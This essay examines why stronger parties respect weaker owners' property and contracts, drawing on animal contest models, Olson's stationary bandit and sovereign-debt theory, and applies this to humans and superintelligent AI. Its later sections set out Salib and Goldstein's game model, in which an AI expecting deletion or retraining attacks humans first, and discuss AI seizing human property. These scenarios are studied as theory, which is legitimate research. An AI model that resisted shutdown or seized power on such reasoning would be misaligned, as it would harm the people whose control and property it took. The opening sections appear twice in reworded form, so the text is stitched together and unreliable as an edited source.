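# Why a stronger party might keep honoring property rights and contracts with weaker ones

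## What property and contracts rest on

Property is the body of rules on who may use and control land, goods and other things of value. A contract is a promise, or an exchange of promises, that a court will enforce. Modern economies run on the two together, and they let people own far more than they could ever defend. A pensioner could not win a fight with her bank or her landlord, yet she draws on her savings every month, because courts and police stand behind her claim. Whoever commands the courts and the police could take those savings, though, and so could anyone strong enough to ignore them. Economists, historians and political theorists have long asked why stronger parties so often leave weaker owners alone, and why they sometimes stop. ("Stronger" has a narrow sense in this question: the stronger party could take the other's property, by force or by changing the law, and the weaker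 party could not prevent it.)

People have recently begun to ask the same question about humans and AI. Some writers expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every task that matters. Such AIs might own property, make contracts and be more powerful than every human institution that now enforces property rights and contracts. Humans would then be in the pensioner's position, with great wealth but unable to protect it themselves.

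### Possession, property and contract

Possession is only control, so a man holding an umbrella possesses it, whoever it belongs to. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘Economics of Property Rights’ Devalues Property and Legal Rights*, reserves the word "property" for a right that a legal authority recognizes and will back. On his account, even a simple sale involves at least a buyer, a seller and the state. A homeowner can borrow against her house because the lender trusts a court to hand it over if she defaults, while a squatter in an identical house has no legal right to pledge.

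Weak owners can exist because of third-party enforcement, in which someone outside a dispute uses force, or the threat of it, against whoever broke the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the example of a woman who owns a steel factory and wants to close it. If her workers occupy the building, she can call the police and need not remove them herself, or even pay for their removal. Neither her own strength nor anyone else's matters. Because owners may sell, give away or bequeath what they have, wealth passes over time to people who were not chosen for their ability to hold on to it. A long-running property system will therefore contain many rich owners who cannot defend themselves.

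Contracts need enforcement for a slightly different reason, because one side usually performs first. Once a builder finishes a roof, for example, the customer would be better off not paying. Courts are one remedy. Where courts are weak, traders tend to deal with the same few partners for years, so a trader who cheats loses all future orders. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which the same parties keep dealing with each other and their conduct now affects their later gains.

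Both remedies weaken when one party is much stronger than the other. A court cannot collect from someone it cannot coerce, and losing the next order matters little to someone who can simply take the goods. What the weaker side then has to fear is expropriation, the taking of property without the owner's consent and without full payment, whether by force or by law. Soldiers may do it, or a legislature may do it with a statute, in perfect legal order. (There is no sharp line between expropriation of the second kind and heavy taxation. A tax of 2% a year on everyone and a tax of 90% on one unpopular group are both takings by law, and they plainly differ in what they do to an owner.)

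The danger hurts the stronger party as well. Suppose a farmer has ten sacks of grain, which he can eat or sow. If he sows them, he harvests thirty. The local ruler promises to take only five of the thirty, which would leave the farmer with twenty-five and both men better off. But once the harvest is in, the ruler gains more by taking all thirty. The farmer foresees this in the spring, so he eats the grain, and the ruler gets nothing even though he was sincere when he made the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nobody can punish him for it.

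Governments that want investment face the same problem. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argues that thriving markets need limits on the state's ability to confiscate wealth, and that limited government provides them by credibly committing the state to honor economic and political rights. He gives federalism, the division of power between a central government and regional ones, much of the credit for this in England and the United States. On this view, a ruler can gain by giving up the power to steal, but someone else in the system must be able to hold the ruler to the bargain. No one could do that to a party strong enough to take everything.

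### Ownership among animals

Animals can respect possession without an enforcer. Many defend territory, and some give way to whoever got there first. Herbert Gintis's favorite case, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes at Econlib (2013), is the speckled wood butterfly. In a wood near Oxford, males hold shafts of sunlight as territory, and a male that finds one occupied tends to leave.

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) explained why such behavior could last among animals without morals. Two animals meet over something worth V expected offspring to each. Each can escalate to a real fight, or display and back off if the other escalates. The loser of a fight is injured, which reduces its expected offspring by D. If D is greater than V and the animals ignore who arrived first, the stable outcome is for each to escalate with probability V/D,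 meaning that a rare mutant with a different habit would do no better. If V = 2 and D = 6, the animals escalate a third of the time, and each gains an average of 0.67 expected offspring per contest.

Now suppose the animals notice who was there first and follow the rule "escalate if owner, retreat if not". Each animal is the owner in half its contests, so it averages 1, and nobody gets hurt. A mutant that always escalates still wins 2 whenever it is the owner. As an intruder, it meets an owner that fights back and averages (2 − 6)/2 = −2, so its overall average is zero. Because the mutant does worse than the animals that follow the rule, the rule persists. Biologists call it the "bourgeois" strategy.

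Some experiments support it. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an unpublished one by a researcher named Gilbert, who used two male swallowtail butterflies of a kind that compete for hilltops in California. He let them occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark in between. After two weeks he released both on the same day. Each had reason to behave as the owner, and they had a long, damaging fight of a kind that intruders normally avoid. In an experiment by Hans Kummer, a male hamadryas baboon spent fifteen minutes alone with a female he had not met before while a second male watched. When the second male was let into the enclosure, he left the pair alone. Kummer later swapped the two males' roles with another female, and again the first to arrive kept her.

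The simple model may explain less than it seems to. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) point out in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* that the opposite rule, under which owners always retreat and intruders always take over, is stable in that model exactly when the bourgeois rule is. Owners also often differ from intruders in ways that matter in a fight. For example, a butterfly that has been basking in the sun may be warmer than its rival. Kokko and colleagues built a fuller model in which an intruder can also wait for an owner to die. Starting from a population in which everybody fights, the most likely outcome was complete or partial respect for owners. Respect held up best where fighting was dangerous and owners died often enough for vacancies to appear. Short-lived intruders with few other chances kept fighting owners. Their review of animal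 experiments did not settle whether respect for owners ever arises without some difference in strength.

Humans seem to fall into similar habits. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson had people forage for electronic food, convertible into cash, through avatars that could fight one another. The first avatar to arrive at a patch of food was more likely to win it, but no such convention appeared when the food was spread evenly and damaging fights were rare. *The evolution of private property* (Gintis 2007) goes further, treating recognition of a territory's holder as a natural form of private property that works without legal institutions, and uses this to explain why people value a thing more once it is theirs. *The Endowment Effect and the Origin of Private Property* (Gintis 2008) adds that most of human evolution happened before any institution protected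 property rights. Caplan points to black markets, which also work without a state to enforce their bargains. Hodgson objects that all of this concerns possession, and that calling it property hides what courts and legitimate authority add.

I would say Hodgson has the better of the argument about words, if only because the animal rule of priority fails just when a weak owner needs it, once that owner can no longer do real damage. Maynard Smith and Parker also analyzed contests between unequal animals. Suppose the larger animal wins a fight with probability x, the prize is worth V, and losing means an injury with a loss of D. If the smaller animal stands its ground, the larger one expects Vx − D(1 − x) from attacking and nothing from walking away, so it walks away only if D/V is greater than x/(1 − x). If it wins nine fights in ten, the injury it risks must outweigh the prize by more than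 nine times. If it wins ninety-nine in a hundred, the injury must outweigh the prize by more than ninety-nine times, and if it always wins, no injury is large enough.

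## What property and contracts rest on

Property is the body of rules on who may use and control land, goods and other things of value. A contract is a promise, or an exchange of promises, that a court will enforce. Modern economies run on the two together, and they let people own far more than they could ever defend. A pensioner could not win a fight with her bank or her landlord, yet she draws on her savings every month, because courts and police stand behind her claim. Whoever commands the courts and the police could take those savings, though, and so could anyone strong enough to ignore them. Economists, historians and political theorists have long asked why stronger parties so often leave weaker owners alone, and why they sometimes stop. ("Stronger" has a narrow sense in this question: the stronger party could take the other's property, by force or by changing the law, and the weaker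 party could not prevent it.)

People have recently begun to ask the same question about humans and AI. Some writers expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every task that matters. Such AIs might own property, make contracts and be more powerful than every human institution that now enforces these rights and agreements. Like the pensioner, humans would then have a great deal of wealth and no means of their own to protect it.

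### Possession, property and contract

Possession is control of a thing, so a man holding an umbrella possesses it, whoever owns it. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘Economics of Property Rights’ Devalues Property and Legal Rights*, reserves the word "property" for a right that a legal authority recognizes and will back. On his account, even a simple sale involves at least a buyer, a seller and the state. A homeowner can borrow against her house because the lender trusts a court to hand it over if she defaults, but a squatter, who only possesses the house he lives in, can't offer it as collateral.

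Weak people can own property because a third party enforces their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the example of a woman who owns a steel factory and wants to close it. If her workers occupy the building, she doesn't have to remove them herself, or even pay for their removal, because she can call the police. In third-party enforcement like this, someone outside the dispute uses force, or threatens it, against whoever broke the rule, so the owner's own strength doesn't matter. And because owners may sell, give away or bequeath their property, wealth passes over time to people who weren't chosen for their ability to defend it, so a property system that has run long enough will contain many rich and defenseless owners.

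Contracts need enforcement for a slightly different reason, which is that one side usually performs first. Once a builder finishes a roof, the customer would be better off not paying. Courts are one remedy. Where courts are weak, traders tend to deal with the same few partners for years, so that anyone who cheats loses all future orders. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which the same parties deal again and again and their conduct now affects what they gain later.

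Both remedies weaken when one party is much stronger than the other. A court cannot collect from someone it cannot coerce, and losing the next order matters little to someone who can simply take the goods. What the weaker side then has to fear is expropriation, the taking of property without the owner's consent and without full payment, whether by force or by law. Soldiers may do it, or a legislature may do it by statute with every formality in place. (There is no sharp line between the second kind and heavy taxation. A tax of 2% a year on everyone and a tax of 90% on one unpopular group are both takings by law, and they plainly differ in what they do to an owner.)

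The danger of seizure hurts the stronger party as well. Suppose a farmer has ten sacks of grain, which he can eat or sow. If he sows them, he harvests thirty. The local ruler promises to take only five of the thirty, which would leave the farmer with twenty-five and both men better off. But once the harvest is in, the ruler gains more by taking all thirty. The farmer knows this in the spring, so he eats the grain and the ruler gets nothing, even if the ruler was sincere when he made the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. Nobody believes the promise because the person making it will later gain by breaking it and nobody can punish him for it.

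Governments that want investment face the same problem. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast 1995) argues that thriving markets need limits on the state's ability to confiscate wealth, and that limited government provides them by credibly committing the state to honor economic and political rights. It gives federalism, the division of power between a central government and regional ones, a critical role in England and the United States. So a ruler can gain by giving up the power to confiscate wealth. But someone must be able to hold the ruler to that commitment, and a party able to take everything has no one above it to do so.

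### Ownership among animals

Animals can respect possession without an enforcer. Many defend territory, and some give way to whoever got there first. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the example of the speckled wood butterfly at Econlib (2013). In a wood near Oxford, males hold shafts of sunlight as territories, and a male that finds one occupied tends to leave.

The biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) worked out why such manners could last in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Two animals compete for something worth V expected offspring to each of them. Each can escalate to a real fight, or display and back off if the other escalates. The loser of a fight is injured, which reduces its expected offspring by D. If D is greater than V and the animals ignore who arrived first, the stable outcome is for each to escalate with probability V/D. "Stable" here means that a rare mutant with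 a different habit would do no better. If V = 2 and D = 6, the animals escalate a third of the time, and a contest is worth 0.67 expected offspring to each on average.

Now suppose the animals can tell who was there first and follow the rule "escalate if owner, retreat if not". Each animal is the owner in half its contests, so it averages 1, and nobody gets hurt. A mutant that always escalates still wins 2 as owner, but as an intruder it faces an owner that fights back, for an expected payoff of (2 − 6)/2 = −2. Its average is 0, less than the others get, so the rule persists. Biologists call this rule the "bourgeois" strategy.

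There is some experimental evidence that animals defer to whichever one took possession first. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment in which a researcher, Gilbert, let two male swallowtail butterflies, which compete for hilltops in California, occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark in between. After two weeks he released both on the same day. Each had reason to behave as the owner, and they fought a long and damaging contest of a kind that intruders normally avoid. In an experiment by Hans Kummer, a male hamadryas baboon spent fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. The second male left the pair alone when Kummer let him into the enclosure. Kummer later swapped the two males' roles with another female, and again the first male to arrive kept her.

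How much this explains about property is less clear than it looks. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) points out that in the simple model the opposite rule, under which owners always retreat and intruders take over, is stable under exactly the same conditions as the bourgeois rule. Owners also often differ from intruders in ways that matter in a fight. For example, a butterfly that owns a sunny spot may be warmer than an intruder because it has been basking there. The paper's fuller model also lets an intruder wait for an owner to die. When everybody fought at the start, the most likely outcome was complete or partial respect for owners. Respect held up best where fighting was dangerous and owners died often enough for vacancies to appear. Short-lived intruders with few other chances kept fighting, whoever was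 there first. The evidence from real animals was inconclusive because most experiments could not separate an animal's willingness to fight from the result of the fight.

Humans fall into similar habits. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson had people forage for electronic food, convertible into cash, through avatars that could fight one another. When the food came in patches, the first avatar to arrive was more likely to win. When the food was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and no such convention appeared. In *The evolution of private property*, the economist Herbert Gintis (2007) treats recognition of a territory's holder as a natural form of private property that works without legal institutions. He uses it to explain why people value a thing more once it is theirs. Caplan points to black markets, which also work without a state to enforce their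 bargains. Hodgson objects that Gintis's evidence concerns possession, and that calling it property hides what courts and legitimate authority add.

The animal rule that the first to arrive keeps the prize protects a weak holder only while the holder can still do real damage. Maynard Smith and Parker also analyzed contests between unequal animals. Suppose the larger animal wins a fight with probability x and the smaller one stands its ground. If the prize is worth V and losing the fight does harm D, the larger animal expects Vx − D(1 − x) from attacking and nothing from walking away, so it walks away only if D/V is greater than x/(1 − x). If it wins nine fights in ten, the harm must be more than nine times the value of the prize. If it wins ninety-nine in a hundred, the harm must be more than ninety-nine times the value, and if it always wins, no injury is large enough to deter it.

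Human societies fill that gap with outsiders who step in, which other animals mostly lack. According to National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged*, Katrin Riedl of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology found that chimpanzees punish an individual that steals food from them but not one that steals from another chimpanzee, even a close relative. There are some exceptions among other animals. *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) lists several species of bee, wasp and ant in which nestmates police workers that lay eggs. High-ranking chimpanzees sometimes break up others' fights, though this is very different from returning stolen food to its owner. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (2012) describes these interventions as rare, and more common when the group is unstable.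 *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model* reports behavior in rats that resembles punishment by outsiders.

Animals have no enforcer on their side against humans. Human law treats animals as things that people own. A thief who takes a cow wrongs the farmer, and no court will recognize a claim by the cow to its field. Welfare and conservation laws limit what people may do to animals, but humans wrote those laws for their own reasons and can repeal them. Other butterflies leave the butterfly's sunlit patch alone, but a logging company can still clear it.

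### The expropriation condition

If a party could take everything and no one can force it to honor the weaker side's property, it needs a reason of its own to honor it. The simple arithmetic economists use for repeated games shows how large a self-interested reason would have to be.

Let c be the yearly benefit the strong get from dealing with the weak, through trade, labor or taxes. Let L be the yearly loss they would suffer if others reacted to a seizure, for instance by refusing to invest. Let K be the one-off gain from seizing, minus what the strong spend or lose in the act of seizing. The risk of injury in the animal contests would be subtracted in the same way. Let d be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain next year is worth relative to the same gain now. At d = 0.95, a hundred dollars next year is worth ninety-five today.

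A party that honors the property collects c this year, then c next year, worth dc today, and so on without end. The sum is c/(1 − d). A party that seizes collects K at once and then loses L every year, for a total of K − L/(1 − d). Honoring is at least as good as seizing when

(c + L)/(1 − d) ≥ K.

This is the expropriation condition. Rearranged, it gives the least patience that will keep the stronger party from seizing property: d must be at least 1 − (c + L)/K. If a seizure is worth 60, yearly dealings are worth 4 and the yearly loss from others' reactions is 2, d must be at least 0.9. This corresponds to an interest rate of about 11%, since a party that can earn 11% elsewhere values next year's dollar at about 90 cents now.

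| What the strong give up by seizing (K = 60) | Honoring pays if d is at least | Equivalent interest rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings and others' reactions (c = 4, L = 2) | 0.90 | 11.1% |
| Dealings only (c = 4, L = 0) | 0.933 | 7.1% |
| Others' reactions only (c = 0, L = 2) | 0.967 | 3.4% |
| Neither (c = 0, L = 0) | none: seizing always pays | none |

At d = 0.95 the strong leave the property alone in the first two cases and take it in the third. With L fixed at 2, they start taking it once c falls below 1. An owner can therefore lose her security simply because the strong come to need her less. A strong party that foresees this can also honor her property for years and seize it later, so its good conduct today is only weak evidence of how it will act after c has fallen.

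In repeated games, patience favors honesty when the gain from cheating is a lump sum, as K is above, but it may not when the prize is land or shares that pay out forever. Suppose the seized asset yields k a year and seizing it costs F up front. Then K is k/(1 − d) − F, and a more patient party puts a higher value on both the asset and the relationship. If seizing is free, the discount factor cancels out, and the stronger party honors the property only when c + L is at least k. If seizing is costly, patience can make theft worthwhile. With k = 5, c + L = 3 and F = 30, the extra 2 a year from seizing is worth 20 at d = 0.90, which is less than F, and 40 at d = 0.95, which is more. This may matter for a superintelligence, which might be very patient.

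The condition also depends on assumptions that can fail in real cases. One is that the loss L is permanent. At d = 0.95, a loss of 2 a year is worth 40 if it lasts forever but only 16 if investors forgive after ten years, and c must then stay above 2.2 rather than 1. Doubt also reduces the expected loss, so a party that sees a one-in-four chance of any reaction will count only a quarter of L.

The formula also treats the strong as a single actor. Suppose instead there are ten of them, and one grabs the whole 60 but bears only a tenth of the lost dealings and a tenth of the reaction. It would need a d of 0.99 to hold back. The other nine may have every reason to stop it, but then their conduct, rather than its own incentives, protects the weak.

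Finally, the condition takes only gain into account. Hodgson draws on psychological evidence that people also obey the law because they think it is moral or its authority is legitimate, regardless of what they gain. A strong party may honor property out of moral scruples even when the condition fails, or seize it because of a grudge even when the condition holds.

The main views on humans and superintelligent AI differ mostly over c and L. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein emphasize c, the gains an AI would keep making from repeated, honest trade with humans. Robin Hanson and Guive Assadi emphasize L, because if AIs rely on the same courts and titles as humans, robbing one class of owners alarms all the rest. Skeptics think the strong can follow the rules among themselves and rob outsiders without alarming anyone who matters, which sets L near zero. Many of them also expect c to vanish once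 AIs do every job better and more cheaply than people. If both claims hold, humans are in the bottom row of the table.

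## The case from repeated trade

A stronger party's most familiar reason to leave a weaker one's property alone is that it wants to keep doing business with the owner. In the expropriation condition, c is the yearly benefit of that business, which a seizure would end. The economist Mancur Olson argued that this motive can restrain even a bandit.

### Bandits who settle down

In the 1920s, the warlords who controlled much of China taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most subjects of one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. Olson (1993) explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, and people who expect to lose everything produce little. A "stationary bandit", who holds one territory and lets nobody else steal there, depends on future harvests. He takes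 only part of each harvest so that his subjects will plant again. He also gains from preventing murder and providing other public goods, as long as his share of the added output exceeds the cost. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

The farmer in the earlier example can eat ten sacks of grain or sow them and harvest thirty. A ruler who takes five sacks every year does better than one who takes all thirty once, provided he values a sack next year at more than five-sixths of a sack today. But the farmer will sow as long as he keeps more than the ten sacks he could have eaten, so a ruler who cares only about revenue will take nineteen. Olson expects this of autocrats in general, and thinks the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all they could. Such a ruler has reason to preserve people's incentive to produce, but he would spare someone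 who merely owns things only to reassure those who still work and save.

The ruler must also expect to be around for the later harvests. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and would pay him 5 a year in taxes. If he expects to rule for ten more years, he collects 50 by leaving the mill alone and 100 by taking it. Olson wrote that history offers no example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts throughout. He thought only secure democracies gave people confidence that such rights would last for generations. (A superintelligence might not age or worry about its heirs, which would remove one cause of short horizons.)

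Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's ruler maximizes profit, while real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not. That seems right about them. An AI might calculate more consistently than they did, but it would be pursuing its own goals, and income from humans might matter little to those goals.

### Repetition and the last round

The mechanism is easier to see between two traders of equal strength. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives payoffs for a sale in which neither side can go to court. With no deal, each gets 1. If both perform, each gets 3, because each values what it receives more than what it gives up. If one cheats, by taking the goods without paying or the money without delivering, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. A single sale is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better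 by cheating whatever the other does, so the sale never happens.

Suppose the same sale comes up every year, and each trader refuses to deal again with anyone who has cheated. An honest trader gets 3 a year. A cheat gets 5 once and then 1 a year. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating if the discount factor d is 0.5 or more, which most traders would meet easily.

This stops working if both know when the last sale will be. If there are ten sales, neither side has any future business to lose in the tenth, so both cheat. Both know this during the ninth, when behaving well can no longer secure honest treatment in the tenth, so they cheat then too. The same reasoning runs back to the first sale. An uncertain ending does much less harm. If every sale has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, a trader with a d of 0.95 acts like one with a d of about 0.86, still well above 0.5. So repetition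 can support honesty between mortal people and firms that may fail, but not if one side can foresee when it will stop needing the other.

### Salib and Goldstein's model

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, apply this reasoning to humans and AIs in a June 2026 article in the *Virginia Law Review*. They consider AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work and has goals that partly conflict with human ones. The law now treats such a system as its owner's property. A system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%, so the owner will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts will take the owner's side. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to attack first. Because a partial attack invites retaliation, each side has reason to try to disable the other permanently.

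| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein assign payoffs to humans and an AI that each choose whether to attack the other, and say that only the order of the payoffs matters. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. Both therefore end up with 1,000, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back.

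Threatening punishment doesn't deter an AI that already expects deletion, because it has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only within narrow limits. Owners could still make AIs work for them but would have to treat them better. This would transfer to the AIs some of the 5,000 that humans get from a one-sided attack. The AIs need more than 1,000 of it to prefer obedience to war, and humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would do at least as well by leaving the AIs alone. A transfer of 1,500 meets both conditions, but if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, no transfer would. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since every gain to the AIs under it is a loss to humans.

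Courts could not enforce a treaty in which AIs and humans promised not to destroy each other. If the AIs broke it and won, there would be no court left and perhaps no humans left to bring a case. If humans broke it, the AIs with a claim would be gone.

Small contracts don't have this problem. An AI needs computing power for almost any goal, and humans own the computers, so it might design a vaccine in exchange for computer time. If either side breaks that deal, the courts still function and can make the offender pay. In the sale described earlier, this lowers the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2, below the 3 that comes from performing, so both perform. For this to work, AIs would need the rights to make contracts, own what they earn, and sue people who harm them, which corporations already have.

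Peace can be worth more than an attack because the two sides can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the game. Trading one vaccine earns each side only 3, and an attack can earn up to 5,000, but after 1,667 rounds of trade each side has earned 5,001. Peace is then the better choice for an AI that expects humans to choose peace too. An AI that expects an attack should still attack first, because 1,000 is better than 0. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual peace and mutual attack are both stable. They recommend granting AIs these rights early, while AIs are still weak, because humans would be giving something up, which would make the grant a believable sign that they mean to cooperate.

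### What the model leaves out

The figure of 1,667 rounds does not account for discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general only add more rounds. This is true only if the parties discount very little from one round to the next. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − d), where d now applies to each round, and that reaches 5,000 only if d is at least 0.9994. If d is lower, no number of rounds is enough. This requirement is less demanding than it looks, because a round can be short. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, 86 rounds a year would be enough, and the article imagines billions of contracts. The deciding factor is the size of the yearly gains from trade relative to the prize. At that rate of discounting, the gains must be about 5% of the prize, which is also what the expropriation condition requires when L is zero.

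The way the model counts an attacker's earnings is harder to defend. An attack at any point gives the attacker a total of 5,000, even if it has already earned 5,001 from trade, whereas an AI that kept its earnings would have 10,001. The difference matters most when the game is close to ending. The article's appendix describes a three-round game, in which an honest round is worth 4 and a one-sided attack 10, and finds that both sides trade to the end for 12 each. If attackers kept their earnings, a player who attacked in the third round could have 8 plus 10, so both sides would attack in the last round and, expecting that, in the earlier rounds too. The article does say, in a footnote, that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds.

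Salib and Goldstein also limit their claim to AIs of "moderate power", meaning roughly human-level systems, with wide margins on both sides. Humans can reliably control weaker systems without any bargain. Systems strong enough to overpower humanity reliably may need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. If those are the first candidates for rights, they write, "We are dead either way." They do think that an AI could be far more capable than people and still have reasons to keep the peace, as long as it would lose something in a war or humans had something to sell. But an AI that might lose a war is not yet a stronger party in the full sense, so the model applies more to peace between rivals than to restraint by a superintelligence.

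Even where peace is rational, it may not preserve what people own. In one of the article's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40% of the total to each side, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. But suppose the AIs have a 95% chance of winning. War is now worth 76% to them and 4% to humans, so a peaceful settlement could leave humans with 24% at most. If humans had owned half of everything, they would have to give up more than half of their property to keep the peace. If the AIs were sure to win and war destroyed nothing, they would do better by fighting than by accepting any settlement that left humans something.

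In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Salib about the last-round problem. If AIs keep improving faster than people do, both sides may foresee a day when AIs can take everything. Humans would then want to strike before that day, and AIs would want to strike before humans did. Salib agreed that foreseeing a war leads to fighting it now, and thought people should be "medium worried" about this. But he said companies and countries mostly behave as if their dealings had no end. The United States, he said, could seize Guatemala's natural resources without meeting any serious military obstacle, and it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. The example is apt because one party is so much stronger. But a seizure would also hurt the US government's standing with other countries and its own voters, so the benefits of trade can't fully explain its restraint.

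Salib added that for this to work, it must not be obvious to either side that the gains from trade will run out. Filan asked whether people should therefore avoid investigating whether they will. Salib preferred to investigate, and to use the years of profitable trade to shape what comes afterward. For example, the law could let an AI keep its rights only if it obeyed rules that slowed further AI progress.

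### Why not rely on reputation?

Filan argued that if repeated dealing keeps people honest, AIs may not need courts at all. When his phone was stolen, suing would have cost more than the phone, and in most of his purchases the seller's reputation is what protects him. Salib agreed that reputation does a lot to keep people honest in an ordinary economy, but thought it builds on law. If the head of an AI company emptied an AI's digital wallet today, he would break no law, because the coins would legally be his. Salib asked people to imagine Apple in that position, with no way to enforce a large contract, no claim against an insider who drained its accounts and no recourse against someone who threatened to burn down its headquarters. Some trade might survive, but the known systems that run on reputation alone tend to be small, close communities whose members deal with each other constantly,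 and strangers who want to make large commitments need more than reputation.

I find this convincing for promises that humans make to AIs, since human courts can coerce humans. It helps much less with promises that AIs make to humans, because Salib and Goldstein themselves say that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts. Once AIs are strong enough to do so, the law gives them no reason to keep a contract beyond the trade they would lose and the way others would react.

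There is some evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Saumitra Jha found less conflict today between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups had a long history of trading. In a randomized trial by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. In most of these cases, though, each side could hurt the other, or a government had authority over both.

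### What countries lose when they default

Government borrowing is a better test, because nobody can easily force a country to pay. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) argue, in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* and in a journal article of the same year, that a country that defaults damages its reputation and risks losing access to foreign credit, so it repays to be able to borrow again. Grossman and Van Huyck's *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* adds that lenders can distinguish repudiation from an excusable default, which follows the kind of bad luck both sides had anticipated. Governments in that model sometimes default but never repudiate, because a trustworthy reputation is worth more to them than the money they would save by repudiating.

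Bulow and Rogoff proved in *Sovereign Debt* (1988, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1989) that the threat of losing future loans will not make a country repay its debts if it can save abroad. In a simplified case, good and bad years alternate, and the country borrows 100 in every bad year and repays 105 in the next good year. One good year it defaults and deposits the 105 in a foreign bank at 5%. In the next bad year it withdraws 110.25 instead of borrowing 100, and in the good year after that it deposits 105 again. It still gives up 105 in each good year, but it has 10.25 more in each bad year and no longer needs a lender. Lenders who foresee this will not lend in the first place. The actual proof allows for uncertain incomes and replaces the bank account with insurance that the country buys in advance.

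Bulow and Rogoff conclude that loans to small developing countries depend on lenders' rights in their own countries, where they can seize a defaulter's assets or obstruct its trade, or on threats to the defaulter's other interests, such as a tariff war. A reputation for repaying does not increase how much such a country can borrow. This result depends on competition among lenders. If a country got something from one lender that it could get nowhere else, it would have a reason to keep that lender happy, but only up to what it would lose by switching.

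This changes how c should be measured. A party that cheats loses only the difference in value between what the victim supplied and what the next best source can supply, however large the trade was. An AI that bought electricity from humans would lose little by robbing them if it could then run the power plants itself.

The historical record mostly supports Bulow and Rogoff. They cite studies by Barry Eichengreen and by Peter Lindert and Peter Morton, which found that poor countries' access to credit depended on how much they traded and how large their economies were, but did not seem to depend on whether they had repaid in the past. Older histories of bond defaults, however, show that a country usually had to settle with its old creditors before it could borrow again. Default therefore did shut countries out for a time, though partly because the earlier lenders still had claims to press.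 *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* notes that after several of the crises that began with Russia's default in 1998, countries seemed to return to the markets faster than in previous decades. This counts against the idea that exclusion from credit is what makes government debt possible.

Defaulters may lose more in other ways. A review by the economist Guido Sandleris finds that studies associate defaults with falling output. Governments often default when their economies are already in trouble, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the default caused. The evidence suggests that the loss of future loans is too small and too brief to explain on its own why governments repay. The remaining explanations, such as seized assets and obstructed trade, all require someone who can still hurt the debtor.

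### When the weak have nothing to sell

Olson remarks that hunter-gatherer tribes had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond his own keep to justify guarding him. Similarly, a stationary bandit has no reason to tax his subjects lightly if they produce nothing he wants. Skeptics expect humans to end up in the subjects' position, with c at zero.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would then fail. Humans could still sell land and other resources, but only until the AIs had bought them. (Guive Assadi's argument, which rests on L, doesn't need humans to keep earning.) They reply by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone worse than you at a job can make sense if your time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant,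 needs an hour and charges $300. Alice should hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 of billable time. In the same way, however capable an AI became, if it were short of computer chips it might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it valued more.

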